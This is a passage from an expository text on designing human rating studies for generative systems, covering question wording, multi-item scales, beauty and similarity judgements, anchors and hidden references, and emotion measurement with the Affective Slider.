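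Cooper, Le Maguer and colleagues (2025), in *Good practices for evaluation of synthesized speech*, tell reviewers that mean opinion scores from separate listening tests cannot be meaningfully compared. Researchers who want to compare their system with an older one should put both in the same test. Scores for animated text have the same limit. The 4.71 in *Wakey-Wakey* came from raters who also saw FOMM's animations, which broke letters apart, so a later tool that scored 4.7 beside a stronger rival might well be better.

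### Rewriting "Is this good?"

Suppose a researcher wants to know which of two tools makes better animated words, and plans to ask "Is this good?" A rater could take "good" to mean pretty, readable, smooth or faithful to the source GIF. The researcher has to choose one. Text-generation researchers have had particular trouble with this: *Twenty Years of Confusion in Human Evaluation* (2020) found more than 200 terms for the aspects of quality that they asked about. If the property is how pleasing the moving word is, the screen might read:

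> You will see short clips of made-up words that move. Watch each clip to the end before you answer. Judge only how pleasing the moving word is to look at. Ignore what the word might mean and how hard the clip may have been to make. If a word is hard to read, lower your rating only if that makes it less pleasing to you. There are no right answers.
>
> How pleasing or displeasing is this moving word to look at?
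>
> 1 Very displeasing
> 2 Displeasing
> 3 Slightly displeasing
> 4 Neither pleasing nor displeasing
> 5 Slightly pleasing
> 6 Pleasing
> 7 Very pleasing
>
> Separate button: I could not judge this clip

The question mentions both directions, so it doesn't lead raters toward a favourable answer. The sentence about hard-to-read words keeps raters from each treating those words differently.

Practice clips come next. Van der Lee and colleagues suggest showing very good and very bad outputs before the real task so that raters can adjust to the range. Here, the researcher might show one clip with broken strokes and stray marks, one with clean letters and fluid motion, and one in between, none of them from the test. The researcher should not say what score each deserves, because that would teach raters the researcher's taste. The bad example also should not always come from the baseline.

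A pilot will reveal ambiguities that the researcher missed. Elangovan and colleagues give the example of "Is there a dog in this image?", a seemingly clear question that leaves workers unsure how to treat a toy dog, half a dog or a wolf. In the procedure they describe, a first group of workers flags ambiguous cases, and the researchers add a few of these to the instructions, with an explanation, before the real task begins. In *Human Evaluation*, Reiter lists insufficient guidelines and training among the common failures of such studies and also suggests a small pilot.

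The study's report should give the exact question, the range of the scale and the size of its steps. Cooper and colleagues include these in the minimum details to report, along with the numbers of listeners, samples and ratings.

### One item or several

The rewritten question is still a single item, and van der Lee and colleagues doubt that one rating can capture a complex idea such as fluency. They add that one seven-point item allows only seven scores, while five such items allow many more. Researchers can also check whether the items agree with one another. Van der Lee and colleagues cite advice to use single items with great caution unless the construct is very simple, clear and one-dimensional.

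The gain in reliability can be large. If the answers to $k$ items have an average correlation of $r$, the reliability of their combined score is

$$R = \frac{k r}{1 + (k - 1) r}.$$

This is a standard form of Cronbach's alpha, the usual check on a Likert scale. With $r = 0.5$, four items give an alpha of 0.8. A high value can be misleading because some of the agreement may come from the items appearing on the same screen. Van der Lee and colleagues report that answers to questions about different properties correlate more strongly when raters answer them together.

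The case for using several items is also stronger for measuring a person than for comparing two systems. A psychologist who wants one patient's anxiety score has only that patient's answers, so a slip on one item matters. Each *Wakey-Wakey* average came from 660 ratings, so random slips largely cancelled out, and the average could take many more than seven values.

Averaging over raters does not, however, correct a misreading that they share. If most people take "pleasing" to mean "tidy", the average of all 660 ratings will include that mistake. Items that measure different aspects of the construct, such as enjoyment and wanting to look again, can expose the problem in a way that four near-synonyms of "pleasing" cannot.

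Extra items also take time that raters could spend on more cases. With four items per property instead of one, the 80 answers that each *Wakey-Wakey* rater gave in Study I would have covered five GIFs instead of 20, and the results would generalize less well to new GIFs. A sensible compromise is to use one item for a narrow property such as similarity of motion. For a broad property such as aesthetic pleasure, researchers can first run a smaller study with several items, then use a single question in the main study only if it ranks the clips much as the full set of items does.

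## Asking about beauty and about likeness to a reference

In many rating studies, raters judge how beautiful an output is and how closely it resembles a reference. *Wakey-Wakey* used one item for each. Neither "beautiful" nor "similar" has a single obvious meaning, so researchers have to decide what they want to know before writing the questions.

### What a question about beauty should leave out

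In *BeauVis*, He, Isenberg and colleagues (2022) equate beauty with aesthetic pleasure, which they define as the pleasure a person takes in an object directly, without reasoning about it. They hold that this pleasure depends on both the object and the viewer. Two people can therefore rate the same picture differently without either being mistaken.

A technically good picture need not be beautiful. Ioannou and Maddock describe a style-transfer study that asked raters to choose the best image, judged by fewer artefacts, less distortion and more detail. A rater who followed those instructions would choose a sharp but dull picture over a beautiful one with a smeared corner.

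Novelty needs its own question too. Baker (2024), in *Style Ambiguity Loss Using CLIP*, trained six versions of an image generator to make art that fits no established style. People rated five images from each version on separate five-point questions about liking, novelty, surprise, ambiguity and complexity. The best-liked version averaged 3.38 for liking but 2.92 for novelty. Another version scored highest on novelty (3.33), surprise, ambiguity and complexity, but came second on liking (3.22). Baker writes that this version scored highest on every measure, which is inconsistent with the paper's own figures. With five images per version, the small gap in liking might not hold for new images. Even so, a single question about "creativity" would have hidden the difference between the two versions. Baker also used two automatic scores meant to predict human appreciation, and the best-liked version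 came last on one of them.

Personal liking is harder to separate from beauty. Raters answering Baker's question, "How much do you like this image", may also judge its subject. Someone who fears snakes may dislike a picture of one and still find its colours beautiful. This can distort a comparison if each system chooses its own subject, but it matters little if both draw the same one. The question about moving words in the previous section mostly avoided this problem by asking how pleasing the word was "to look at".

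### How researchers build a scale for beauty

He and colleagues found that visualization researchers usually made up their own questions about beauty. One study used a scale from "ugly" to "beautiful", another from "very hideous" to "very beautiful", and a third asked how appealing a graphic was. Nobody had checked whether these questions measured the same thing. He and colleagues therefore developed a scale of several items for judging charts and other pictures of data, in four steps:

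1. **Collecting words.** They searched 3,189 visualization papers, found relevant rating terms in 68 of them, and asked 31 experts for more. This gave 209 terms.
2. **Thinning the list.** They cut the list to 37 terms and had experts rate how relevant each was to aesthetic pleasure. They kept 31.
3. **Trying the words out.** In an online study, 1,001 people used the remaining terms to rate 15 varied charts. The researchers then ran an exploratory factor analysis, which finds groups of ratings that rise and fall together, and checked how reliable shorter lists would be.
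4. **Checking the result on new data.** In another online study, people rated three charts with the final items. The researchers tested whether the answers still behaved like measurements of one thing. They also tested whether the scores agreed with other measures of aesthetic pleasure (convergent validity) and differed from measures of other properties (discriminant validity).

The final items are "enjoyable", "likable", "pleasing", "nice" and "appealing". Raters say how strongly they agree with each, from 1 to 7, and all five answers count equally towards the score.

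These words all describe the viewer's pleasure, not its cause. Some older scales mixed the two. One scale for websites included the items "symmetrical" and "uses special effects", which critics said were not necessarily aesthetic judgements. An animation system that added special effects to everything would gain points on such a scale even if viewers disliked them. A later scale for designed objects measured pleasure separately from likely causes such as novelty and unity.

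The five words are close to synonyms, so people naturally answer them alike. This agreement shows that the scale is reliable, but the evidence that it measures beauty comes mainly from the experts' ratings and the validity checks. He et al. designed and tested the scale for first impressions of data visualizations, without interaction or context, so a researcher who uses it for animated words should check it again on a few dozen clips. The scale also can't be used to determine why people enjoyed one picture more than another.

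In *PREVis*, Cabouat, He and colleagues (2024) applied the same procedure to how readable people find a chart. Their scale has 11 items in four groups, covering how easy the chart is to understand, how clear its layout is, and how easily people can read single values and larger patterns. Researchers average the items within each group but not across groups, because a chart can have a clear layout and still be hard to understand. Cabouat and colleagues recommend an "I don't know" option, which researchers count as a missing answer, and warn that the scores are useful only for comparisons.

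During development, participants had to complete a reading task with each chart before rating it. Studies of animated lettering could similarly ask raters to type the word they saw before rating its legibility. A misreading, such as "bog" for "dog", is more useful evidence than a legibility score of 5.

### How much taste people share

People rate beauty differently even on a well-tested scale. *Intense Beauty Requires Intense Pleasure* analysed beauty ratings for OASIS, a set of photographs that emotion researchers often use. The average ratings from two random halves of the raters correlated at 0.976, but the ratings from pairs of individuals correlated at only 0.40 on average. A few people's tastes were the opposite of everyone else's.

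Both figures can be true because averaging cancels out individual differences. The earlier formula for the reliability of several items also works for raters. In this case, $k$ is the number of people in each group, $r$ is the average correlation between two people's ratings, and $R$ is the expected correlation between the averages of two such groups.

With $r = 0.4$, about 60 people in each group are enough for a correlation of 0.976. The table shows the correlation for smaller and larger groups, and how much it falls when people's tastes are less alike.

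| Raters in each group | $R$ when $r = 0.4$ | $R$ when $r = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.87 | 0.53 |
| 30 | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.92 |

A rating study will often be nearer the right-hand column, because two systems' versions of the same word may differ only slightly, whereas a varied set of photographs contains some that nearly everybody finds more beautiful than others. The style-transfer studies that Ioannou and Maddock reviewed had between 10 and 220 raters. Ten raters could be enough to show that one system's output is clearly bad, but not to rank several competent systems by beauty.

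Research on taste separates the shared part from the individual part by dividing up the variation in the ratings. *A data-driven, hyper-realistic method for visualizing individual mental representations of faces* describes three sources of variation. Some faces please everyone more than others do, some raters give higher scores to everything, and particular raters favour particular faces. If everyone prefers smiling faces, that preference belongs to the first source. The third is private taste. A simple index of how private a judgement is leaves out the raters' general generosity:

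$$b = \frac{V_{\text{private}}}{V_{\text{shared}} + V_{\text{private}}}.$$

When the index is above 0.5, private taste accounts for more of the variation than shared taste. To estimate the index well, researchers need people to rate some items twice, since otherwise they can't tell a careless answer from an unusual taste. The precision of the index is also hard to state. *Warm, lively, rough?* compared art history students with lay people but gave no margins of error for its index, on the grounds that the usual ones would be misleading, so it could not test whether the two groups differed.

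The balance between private and shared taste probably depends on what people are judging. *Private and Shared Taste in Art and Face Appreciation* argues that people know certain standards for faces, such as smooth skin and youth, but may have no common standard for abstract art. To test this, half of the participants answered "How much do others like it?" instead of "How much do I like it?" A rating study should normally ask how much the raters themselves like something, because asking how much others like it makes them guess the study's result.

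People can also enjoy different things in the same work. *Aesthetic experience models human learning* points out that one listener may enjoy a piece's tempo, another its harmony and a third the player's skill, and that some people enjoy sadness in music. Adding raters makes the average rating more precise, but the average can still hide these differences in taste. For example, an animation that everyone rates 4 has the same average as one that half the raters rate 7 and the other half rate 1. A designer choosing between them would want to know about the split, so researchers should publish the spread of the ratings and the share of raters who preferred each system.

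### Similar in what respect?

Any two things are alike in some way, so a question about likeness is harder than it seems, even though raters have a reference to compare the output with. An animated word may share a puppy's rhythm, bounce or direction of travel, and each rater may pay attention to a different one. Medin, Goldstone and Gentner (1993), in *Respects for Similarity*, argue that similarity is a useful idea only if one can specify the respects in which two things are alike. They add that comparing things helps people settle on those respects. Raters can therefore answer a vague question about likeness, but they may not all settle on the same respects.

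Tversky (1977), in *Features of Similarity*, gave a mathematical account of how people make such judgements. Suppose an output $a$ has the set of features $A$, and its reference $b$ has the set $B$. In Tversky's contrast model, the similarity of $a$ to $b$ is

$$S(a,b) = \theta f(A \cap B) - \alpha f(A - B) - \beta f(B - A).$$

Here $f$ measures how prominent a set of features is. The first term covers the features that the output and the reference share, the second those that only the output has, and the third those that only the reference has. The weights $\theta$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the task. In one test, 40 people listed the features of 12 vehicles and 48 others rated how similar the vehicles were. The ratings correlated at 0.68 with the number of shared features and at −0.36 with the number of features that only one vehicle had.

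The model allows $a$ to be more similar to $b$ than $b$ is to $a$. Tversky proposed that people concentrate on the thing they are asked about, so that $\alpha$ is larger than $\beta$. Two groups of 77 students rated the similarity of the same 21 pairs of countries, with the order of each pair reversed for the second group. On average, ratings were higher when the less prominent country came first, as in "the degree to which Poland is similar to the USSR".

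The same thing happened with letters in another experiment, in which 32 people saw two letters flash up one after the other and said whether they were identical. One letter in each pair was a standard that they knew in advance. People wrongly answered "same" 17.1% of the time when the other letter formed part of the standard, as F forms part of E, and 12.4% of the time when the standard formed part of the other letter.

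Suppose that an animated word in a rating study shares six equally prominent features with a GIF of a puppy, adds one stray movement and leaves out four of the puppy's movements. Let $\theta = 1$, $\alpha = 0.8$ and $\beta = 0.2$. The similarity of the word to the GIF is then $6 - 0.8 \times 1 - 0.2 \times 4 = 4.4$, while the similarity of the GIF to the word is $6 - 0.8 \times 4 - 0.2 \times 1 = 2.6$. The first wording gives more weight to each movement the system added, and the second gives more weight to each movement it left out. Asking "How similar are these to each other?" should weight both equally, but raters must still decide which features count.

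Tversky accepts that treating similarity as symmetric is a useful approximation in many settings, so the order in which a question names the two things matters less than whether it says how they should be similar. Researchers should choose one order and keep to it, but they gain more by specifying the kind of similarity. *Wakey-Wakey* specified movement when it asked whether the text and the GIF "move similarly", though raters still had to decide whether timing matters more than direction.

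### Rating, choosing and spotting the machine's work

Two font projects from 2017 illustrate the main ways of asking about likeness. Miyazaki, Tsuchiya and colleagues presented a system that completes a Japanese font from 15 sample characters (*Automatic Generation of Typographic Font from a Small Font Subset*, 2017). They showed 14 people a font's original characters, then four-character phrases made up of original characters, the new system's characters or those of an older system. The raters scored each phrase's similarity to the originals from 1 ("bad") to 5 ("excellent").

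In a second task, the same people looked at 150 characters from each of the five fonts, 50 from each source, and picked the ones they thought a computer had made. The table gives the lowest and highest averages across the five fonts.

| Source of the characters | Likeness, out of 5 | Raters who thought a computer made them |
|---|---|---|
| Original font | 4.5–4.9 | 1–6% |
| New system | 4.3–4.6 | 7–13% |
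| Older system | 1.1–1.5 | 86–98% |

Miyazaki and colleagues conclude that people have difficulty telling the new system's characters from the originals. The first task supports this, since in one font the new characters even scored slightly higher than the originals. But in the second task, raters suspected the new characters more often than the originals in all five fonts. In the Tsunoda font, they suspected 13% of the new characters and 1% of the originals. The older system's obvious failures may also have made the new characters look better. A third of the characters on the page were badly broken, and a rater who had marked all of those might well have stopped looking. A page with only originals and new characters would have been a harder test.

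Asking raters to spot machine-made items also measures something narrower than likeness, because a well-drawn character in the wrong font could look handmade. Raters who know how many fakes to expect may answer by elimination. Ioannou and Maddock describe a style-transfer study that guarded against this by showing ten artworks at a time, of which between two and four were generated.

Xiao, Zhang and Zheng (2017) used forced choice instead for *FontCode*, a system that hides a message in a document by slightly changing the shapes of its letters. They needed shapes that readers would hardly notice. They generated 400 variants of each letter and showed raters two at a time, asking which looked closer to the original. Each rater answered 20 questions, four of which repeated one pair in different orders, and the researchers rejected anyone who was inconsistent more than once. About 200 people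 took part for each letter. The researchers then gave every variant a likeness score using the Bradley–Terry model, which estimates scores from pairwise choices.

Choosing the closer of two letters is easier than deciding whether a letter deserves a 3 or a 4, and it picks up differences too small to change a rating. But raters have to choose even if both variants are poor. Xiao and colleagues rescaled each letter's scores to run from 0 to 1 and kept the variants above 0.85. That threshold selects variants near the top of their own group, but showing that a reader would fail to notice them would need a separate test with the original beside each variant.

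Direct ratings are suited to measuring how close a system's output is to its reference. To show that the output is closer than a rival system's, researchers can use forced choice, where raters pick the closer of the two. Text researchers use both methods to test whether a paraphrase preserves a sentence's meaning.

### Giving the scale a top and a bottom

Miyazaki and colleagues mixed originals in with the generated characters as hidden references, which raters score without being told that they are originals. Hidden references show what score a perfect output would get in practice. Here even the originals averaged less than 5, so the new system's 4.3 was closer to a perfect output's score than it looked.

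Hidden references can also reveal careless raters. Ioannou and Maddock mention a study of realism that included untouched photographs and dropped raters who scored those photographs too low on average. Researchers should set that cut-off before they see the results, so that they can't choose one that helps their system.

At the other end of the scale, the older font system served as an anchor, like the deliberately poor samples in MUSHRA, although its makers had not meant it to. With both ends in place, researchers can express a system's score $s$ as a share of the distance between them:

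$$p = \frac{s - s_{\text{anchor}}}{s_{\text{hidden}} - s_{\text{anchor}}}.$$

In both the Ibara and Tsunoda fonts, the new system scored 4.3 and the older system 1.1. The originals scored 4.5 in Ibara, which gives $p = 3.2/3.4 = 0.94$, and 4.9 in Tsunoda, which gives $p = 3.2/3.8 = 0.84$. Despite its equal scores, the new system therefore fell further short of the originals in Tsunoda, which is also the font in which raters most often spotted the new characters. With only 14 raters, the exact values are uncertain.

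An anchor should be poor in the quality being rated. For similarity of motion, a good anchor would be a clean, attractive word animated with the motion of a different GIF. If the anchor is also ugly, raters can give it a low score without looking at the motion. Ratings of beauty can't include a hidden reference, because nobody can supply a perfectly beautiful animation, but the still lettering in *Wakey-Wakey* was a useful substitute.

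### When an ugly output loses marks for likeness

Raters may have given FOMM's broken letters lower marks for similarity of motion because the letters were ugly. Psychologists call this a halo effect, where a good or bad overall impression affects judgements of separate qualities. The reverse can also happen, where a faithful copy seems more attractive because the rater admires its accuracy.

One precaution is to tell raters what to ignore. Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026), in *Barycentric Guidance*, did this for a system that changes facial expressions. They showed each of 66 raters 20 of 50 source faces, each with a target emotion and two edited versions, one from the new system and one from an older system called EmoStyle. They told raters to "focus on photo-realism only; ignore the emotion" when judging realism, and to leave out identity and emotion when judging background,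 clothing and other details. The table shows how many of the 50 comparisons each system won.

| Question | New system | EmoStyle | Equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closer to the target emotion | 40 | 9 | 1 |
| More realistic | 15 | 33 | 2 |
| Better at preserving identity | 8 | 41 | 1 |
| Better at preserving other details | 36 | 11 | 3 |

No system won all four questions, so raters clearly told some of these properties apart rather than simply favouring one system throughout. But the study can't show how much the instructions helped, because no group answered without them. Raters also answered all four questions about one pair of edits before moving on to the next, so an impression could easily carry over from one answer to another. As the previous section mentioned, answers to different questions correlate more strongly when raters give them together.

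Asking about beauty and likeness in separate blocks reduces this risk. Raters can first judge the beauty of every output without seeing any references, then judge likeness with the outputs in a new order. Hiding the references matters because they affect people's answers. Ioannou and Maddock cite a test with 20 people in which leaving out the source photograph and painting significantly changed the responses. If the budget allows, researchers can give each block to different people, so that nobody rates a clip's likeness while remembering that they found it ugly.

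Researchers can also measure directly how much a clip's looks affect its similarity ratings. They could take a clip that copies a GIF's motion well and make a second version with the same movement in a muddy, unpleasant colour. The colour must still stand out from the background, or the motion will be harder to see. If the first clip averages 5.2 for similarity of motion and the second 4.5, raters have taken off 0.7 points for ugliness. If a system's clips then look much better than its baseline's, a 0.6-point lead on similarity is little evidence that the system copies motion more faithfully.

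### Why an exact copy can fail

A face-editing system that returned the original photograph untouched would preserve identity perfectly and look entirely realistic, but it would not have changed the expression. EmoStyle had a milder form of this problem. On a diagram where valence and arousal each run from −1 to 1, its edits moved faces by 0.46 on average, against a target of 0.86. The new system's edits moved them by 0.91.

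Mannering and colleagues argue that their system lost on realism and identity because its edits were larger. In an automatic comparison of 465 small edits from each system, theirs scored slightly higher on identity (0.686 against 0.666). They also found that a face-recognition program's similarity scores for photographs of the same actor fell as the actor's expression grew stronger. Both findings make the explanation plausible, but neither involved human raters or shows that the large edits preserve identity. When the team ran its method on a different image editor, identity scores on one set of faces rose from 0.55 to 0.72, while emotion accuracy barely changed. Some of the loss therefore came from the underlying editor. A fairer test would have people compare edits of equal strength.

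Style transfer has the same problem with two references, the photograph and the painting. Suppose raters score likeness to each from 0 to 6:

| Output | Likeness to the painting's style | Likeness to the photograph's scene | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy of the painting | 6 | 0 | 3 |
| Untouched photograph | 0 | 6 | 3 |
| Modest but genuine transfer | 3 | 2 | 2.5 |

Both copies score higher than the only output that does the task. Telling raters to judge brushwork and colour and ignore the subject would not help, because the copied painting gets both exactly right. Raters are correct to give it a 6, but the question covers only part of what the output has to do.

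Multiplying the two scores would fix this example, since both copies would get 0 and the genuine transfer 6. But the details of the formula matter. Ioannou and Maddock describe an automatic score called ArtFID, for which lower is better:

$$\text{ArtFID} = (1 + d) \times (1 + \mathrm{FID}).$$

Here $d$ is the average visual distance between the outputs and their photographs, and FID compares the outputs as a group with the paintings. If a system just returned the paintings, FID would be 0 and the score would be $1 + d$, which is usually less than 2. A genuine transfer with $d = 0.5$ and an FID of 20 would score 31.5, which is far worse.

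Human studies of style transfer can have the same problem. According to Ioannou and Maddock, most of them ask raters for their "favourite" image, and some don't show raters the source photograph and painting. In such a study, an exact copy of a Van Gogh might well win. Other studies ask separately about content, style and overall quality, so readers can at least see when an output fails on one of them. Studies that show raters both sources could also ask more directly, "How well does this work as the photograph repainted in the style of the painting?" An exact copy of either source should then get a low score.

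None of this applies to Miyazaki and colleagues' fonts, because their system was supposed to draw the characters that the font's designer would have drawn. An exact copy would have been a complete success.

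## Measuring emotion with sliders and other scales

Researchers often measure emotion with two questions, one about valence and one about arousal, whereas they can ask about beauty or likeness in a single question. The two scales come from psychologist James Russell's 1980 model, which treats each emotion as a point on a map. Valence runs from unpleasant on the left to pleasant on the right, and arousal runs from inactive at the bottom to activated at the top. Excitement is therefore at the top right, anger at the top left, gloom at the bottom left and calm at the bottom right.

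*AffectTracker* (Fourcade, Malandrone et al., 2025) explains that supporters of the model think it describes feelings better than a list of separate emotions does. Researchers have struggled to match the emotions on such lists to distinct bodily responses or brain regions. The model also suits generative systems, because a user can ask for a slightly calmer melody by changing one number.

### What two numbers leave out

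Anger and fear are both unpleasant and highly activated, so they lie close together on the map. Suppose a system has to animate a word angrily, and the target is 20 for valence and 80 for arousal on scales from 0 to 100. If the average ratings are $v$ and $a$, and the targets are $v^*$ and $a^*$, the distance between them is

$$d = \sqrt{(v - v^*)^2 + (a - a^*)^2}.$$

In one version the word trembles, and everyone takes it for frightened. Its ratings are 18 and 78, only 2.8 points from the target. In another version the word is clearly but mildly angry. Its ratings are 35 and 65, which is 21.2 points from the target. The first version scores much better even though it conveys the wrong emotion.

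Mixed emotions can be hard to detect from a valence rating. A listener who hears both joy and sorrow in a song may choose the middle of the scale, and so may a listener who hears neither.

### From the Manikin to the Affective Slider

The Self-Assessment Manikin, which Bradley and Lang introduced in 1994, uses rows of cartoon figures in place of words. The figures go from frowning to smiling in the valence row, and from sleepy to wide awake in the arousal row, with a growing explosion in the figure's middle. A third row measures dominance, or how much in control the rater feels, with a figure that grows from very small to very large. Raters mark a figure or the gap between two, which gives nine points in the usual version.

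The Manikin's standard instructions run to more than 500 words, and volunteers in one laboratory kept asking what its pictures meant. Betella and Verschure designed a replacement there, which they describe in *The Affective Slider* (2016). It has two sliders, one above the other in random order. The valence slider runs from an unhappy face to a happy one, the arousal slider runs from a sleepy face to a wide-awake one, and wedges underneath indicate intensity. Everything is grey because colours carry emotional associations. Raters need no written instructions.

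The Affective Slider has no slider for dominance, which Betella and Verschure considered redundant and inconsistent across studies. This is a loss for studies of animated words or melodies. Angry people tend to feel in control and frightened people don't, so dominance is the dimension most likely to distinguish anger from fear.

To test the sliders against the Manikin, Betella and Verschure recruited 400 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk and kept 309, dropping the rest for problems such as unfinished questionnaires, repeat attempts and browser windows too small to show the page. Of these 309, 156 used the sliders and 153 used the Manikin. Each person rated 60 photographs drawn at random from a standard set of 1,178 that psychologists use to provoke emotion. Betella and Verschure averaged the ratings for each photograph on each scale and found a rank correlation between the two scales of 0.852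 for valence and 0.860 for arousal.

These figures may understate how alike the two tools are, because different people used each one and each photograph's average came from only about eight people per tool. By the reliability formula given earlier for groups of raters, if two people's ratings typically correlate at 0.42, the averages of two groups of eight will correlate at about 0.85 even when both groups use the same tool.

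The photographs, however, covered a very wide emotional range, which makes high correlations easier to get. The result doesn't show that the sliders can distinguish between two mildly cheerful words, and the experiment didn't test whether a person would rate the same photograph the same way twice. *HDRPS+*, which presents a newer picture-based scale, found no reliability analyses for the earlier scales it reviewed, including the Affective Slider, and attributes their absence to how quickly feelings change.

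Betella and Verschure also compared their new Manikin ratings with the published ones for the same photographs. The correlation was 0.90 for valence but only 0.58 for arousal. For the 204 photographs originally rated most arousing, the median arousal rating fell from 6.46 to 5.81 out of 9. Betella and Verschure suggest that heavy exposure to exciting media has dulled people's responses. Some of the fall was probably chance, since they had picked those photographs for their high original scores, and the new raters, more than half of them Indian, may have differed from the original ones. Whatever the cause, old ratings are a poor baseline for new outputs, so a team comparing an animated word with its source GIF should have the same people rate both.

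### Felt and perceived emotion

A listener can tell that a melody is sad without feeling sad. Perceived emotion is what the melody seems to express, felt emotion is what it makes the listener feel, and the wording of the question determines which one a study measures.

Betella and Verschure asked people to show "how you actually feel", so their validation covers only felt emotion. *Wakey-Wakey* used the same sliders and also asked raters for "your emotion", but interpreted the answers as perceived emotion. A rater who recognises the anger in a word but is amused by it moves the valence slider towards happiness, and the study wrongly records that the word failed to convey anger.

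A similar mismatch may have affected *AffectGAN*, by Galanos, Liapis and Yannakakis (2021). They generated pictures from prompts such as "a happy cityscape" and asked 50 people, "What emotional state does this image elicit?" For happy prompts, only 36% of answers matched the emotion in the prompt. Raters chose happiness in 12% of all answers, and Galanos and colleagues suspect that people were reluctant to say a picture made them happy. Asking what the picture expressed would have removed that obstacle, because people can recognise a landscape as cheerful without feeling cheerful themselves.

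Other researchers have asked about perceived emotion directly. *Affective Affordance of Message Balloon Animations* (2023), a study of animated speech balloons for chat apps, asked which emotion the sender was conveying. Mentioning the sender makes the question easy to understand and fits the purpose of a message. In *AImoclips*, Go, Han and colleagues (2025) asked for the pleasure and arousal "conveyed by this music clip".

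Even with that wording, ratings may reflect how much listeners enjoyed the music. Go and colleagues compared two commercial music generators, Suno and Udio, with four open-source ones. Listeners heard the commercial clips as more pleasant than intended and the open-source clips as less pleasant. Go and colleagues suggest that people hear pleasanter emotions in music they like or in cleaner sound. The scale ran from "very unpleasant" to "very pleasant", which can describe the quality of a recording as well as an emotion. A well-played lament, for example, expresses sadness but is very pleasant to listen to. Labels such as "expresses a very negative emotion" would be clearer.

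Whether to measure perceived or felt emotion depends on what the system is for. *AffectMachine-Pop* (Agres, Dash and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that composes pop music to order and may one day help people regulate their moods. In their listening test, the researchers measured only the emotion people perceived, leaving felt emotion to later work. For a therapeutic tool, measuring felt emotion is more important, since a patient may recognise music as calm and stay anxious.

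A study of animated words could ask, "What emotion does the moving word seem to express? Answer even if you do not feel it yourself." To measure felt emotion, it could ask, "How did you feel while you watched the moving word?" Researchers who need both answers can put the questions in separate blocks, as with beauty and likeness.

### How precise a slider is

A slider that runs from 1 to 100 can record more precise ratings than seven labelled answers, but only if people know what rating they want to give and can place the marker there.

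People can easily move a slider to the value they intend. Cloos, Siepe and colleagues (2025), in *Accuracy and Consistency of Visual Analog Scales in Ecological Momentary Assessment*, studied 3,761 Norwegian adults who had signed up to report their moods on their phones four times a day for 30 days. At the end, the researchers asked them to set a slider to exactly 31 in one attempt. The average answer was 31.01, and 87% of people set it between 30 and 32. However, they had just had a month of practice, and those who had dropped out never took the test.

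People also have to interpret the scale, and they differ more in how they do this. On a slider for happiness from 0 to 100, 82% placed "neutral" between 45 and 55. The others tended to place it at their own average mood during the month. Before and after the month, Cloos and colleagues also had people imagine four situations, such as losing a wallet, and rate how happy or sad they and others would be. The median change was zero for 12 of the 16 ratings and at most five points for the rest. Individual ratings changed much more. For people's own sadness at losing a wallet, 95% of the changes lay between a fall of 37 points and a rise of 48.

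Dragging a marker adds a little error. Angelike and Reips (2026), in *Measurement error is lower for visual analogue scales than for slider scales*, asked 222 people to find positions such as 33% on an unnumbered line. Those who clicked on an empty line missed by 2.72 points on average, and those who had to drag a marker missed by 3.66. The marker's starting position (left, right or middle) made no clear difference. Phone users missed by 4.77 points and computer users by 3.32, but only 23 people used phones. Angelike and Reips also mention an experiment with 28 students in which, on phones, dragging worked better than clicking, so the best format for phones is still uncertain.

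Errors of this size hardly affect a rating study's averages. If 33 raters each miss by about 3.7 points in random directions, their mean will usually be off by less than one point.

The starting position also matters because, if the marker begins at 50, researchers cannot tell a considered neutral answer from an untouched slider. Suppose that 29 raters give a happy word 80 for valence and four click past the question. The average falls to 76.4, so the word seems less happy than the 29 raters judged it to be. Starting in the middle can also have the opposite effect. Vollbracht, Ottenstein and colleagues (2026), in *Slider versus Likert scales*, cite a study in which a slider that started in the middle received fewer answers there, possibly because people felt obliged to move it. They avoided both problems by showing no marker until the person touched the line.

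Vollbracht and colleagues also tested whether a slider's extra precision is useful. They randomly assigned 406 people to report their moods on their phones over three weeks, using either 101-point sliders or five-point scales. The two formats did not differ significantly in reliability or in how well the answers tracked related measures such as stress. Vanhasbroeck, Vanbelle and colleagues (2024) reached a similar conclusion in *Chasing consistency*, which used a faster task. 1,398 people played a game of chance and reported their feelings as they went, without knowing that the same sequence of wins and losses repeated several times. Their answers were moderately to highly consistent, whichever type of scale they used.

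Most of this evidence concerns people's own moods. Someone who rates a moving word has less information to judge by, and may need a few examples to settle on a standard. *The Chart Excites Me!* (Lan, Wu and colleagues, 2022) piloted the Affective Slider on charts with blurred text. Several of the ten pilot raters said they had felt unsure of their ratings until they had seen several charts. The researchers then added three varied examples to the introduction for the main study of 184 people. Showing examples first probably improves the data more than choosing a finer scale does.

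A single rating is enough for a three-second clip of a moving word, but in a longer work the emotion can change several times before the rater answers. Fourcade and colleagues therefore had people use a thumb to move a point on the valence–arousal map while they watched virtual-reality videos. These continuous ratings agreed with a single rating given afterwards when the videos lasted one minute, but they captured changes that the single rating missed in a more eventful 23-minute experience.

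### Scoring ratings by their distance from a target

Researchers can judge whether outputs conveyed the right emotion by measuring how far the ratings fall from a target, checking whether the ratings put the outputs in the right order, or counting how many people name the intended emotion. These methods can lead to different conclusions about the same system.

Go and colleagues measured the distance between listeners' ratings of generated music and ratings of the emotion words used to generate it. They gave six music generators 12 words, such as "happy", "scared" and "tranquil", and made 14 ten-second clips for each word with each generator. Each of 111 Korean-speaking listeners received 56 clips and rated their valence and arousal from 1 to 9. The target ratings came from a published dictionary in which people had rated the words themselves. The analysis covered the 991 clips with at least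 four ratings. For every generator, listeners rated the clips as more neutral than the words. Their ratings clearly separated clips meant to be calm from clips meant to be energetic, but overlapped much more between clips meant to be pleasant and clips meant to be unpleasant.

The dictionary ratings are a doubtful target because ten seconds of music may never seem as unpleasant as the word "scared" does on its own, however good the composer. The listeners also answered in Korean, while the dictionary rates English words. Comparisons between the six generators are safer, since all had the same targets. Researchers could include clips by human composers as hidden references to learn how close any music could come to the dictionary ratings.

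The distance between ratings and a target also depends on whether researchers average the ratings before or after calculating the distance. If the target is 80 and two raters answer 60 and 100, their average matches the target even though each rater missed by 20. Reports should therefore state whether an error is for the average rating or the typical rater.

### Scoring by order

A 2025 image generator takes a caption and a target valence and arousal, each between −3 and 3. Its developers compared it with a simpler baseline, in which the language model GPT-4 rewrote the caption to suit the target and an ordinary image model then drew it. Twenty college students received shuffled sets of five images whose targets differed in valence or in arousal. They put each set in order and estimated each image's value.

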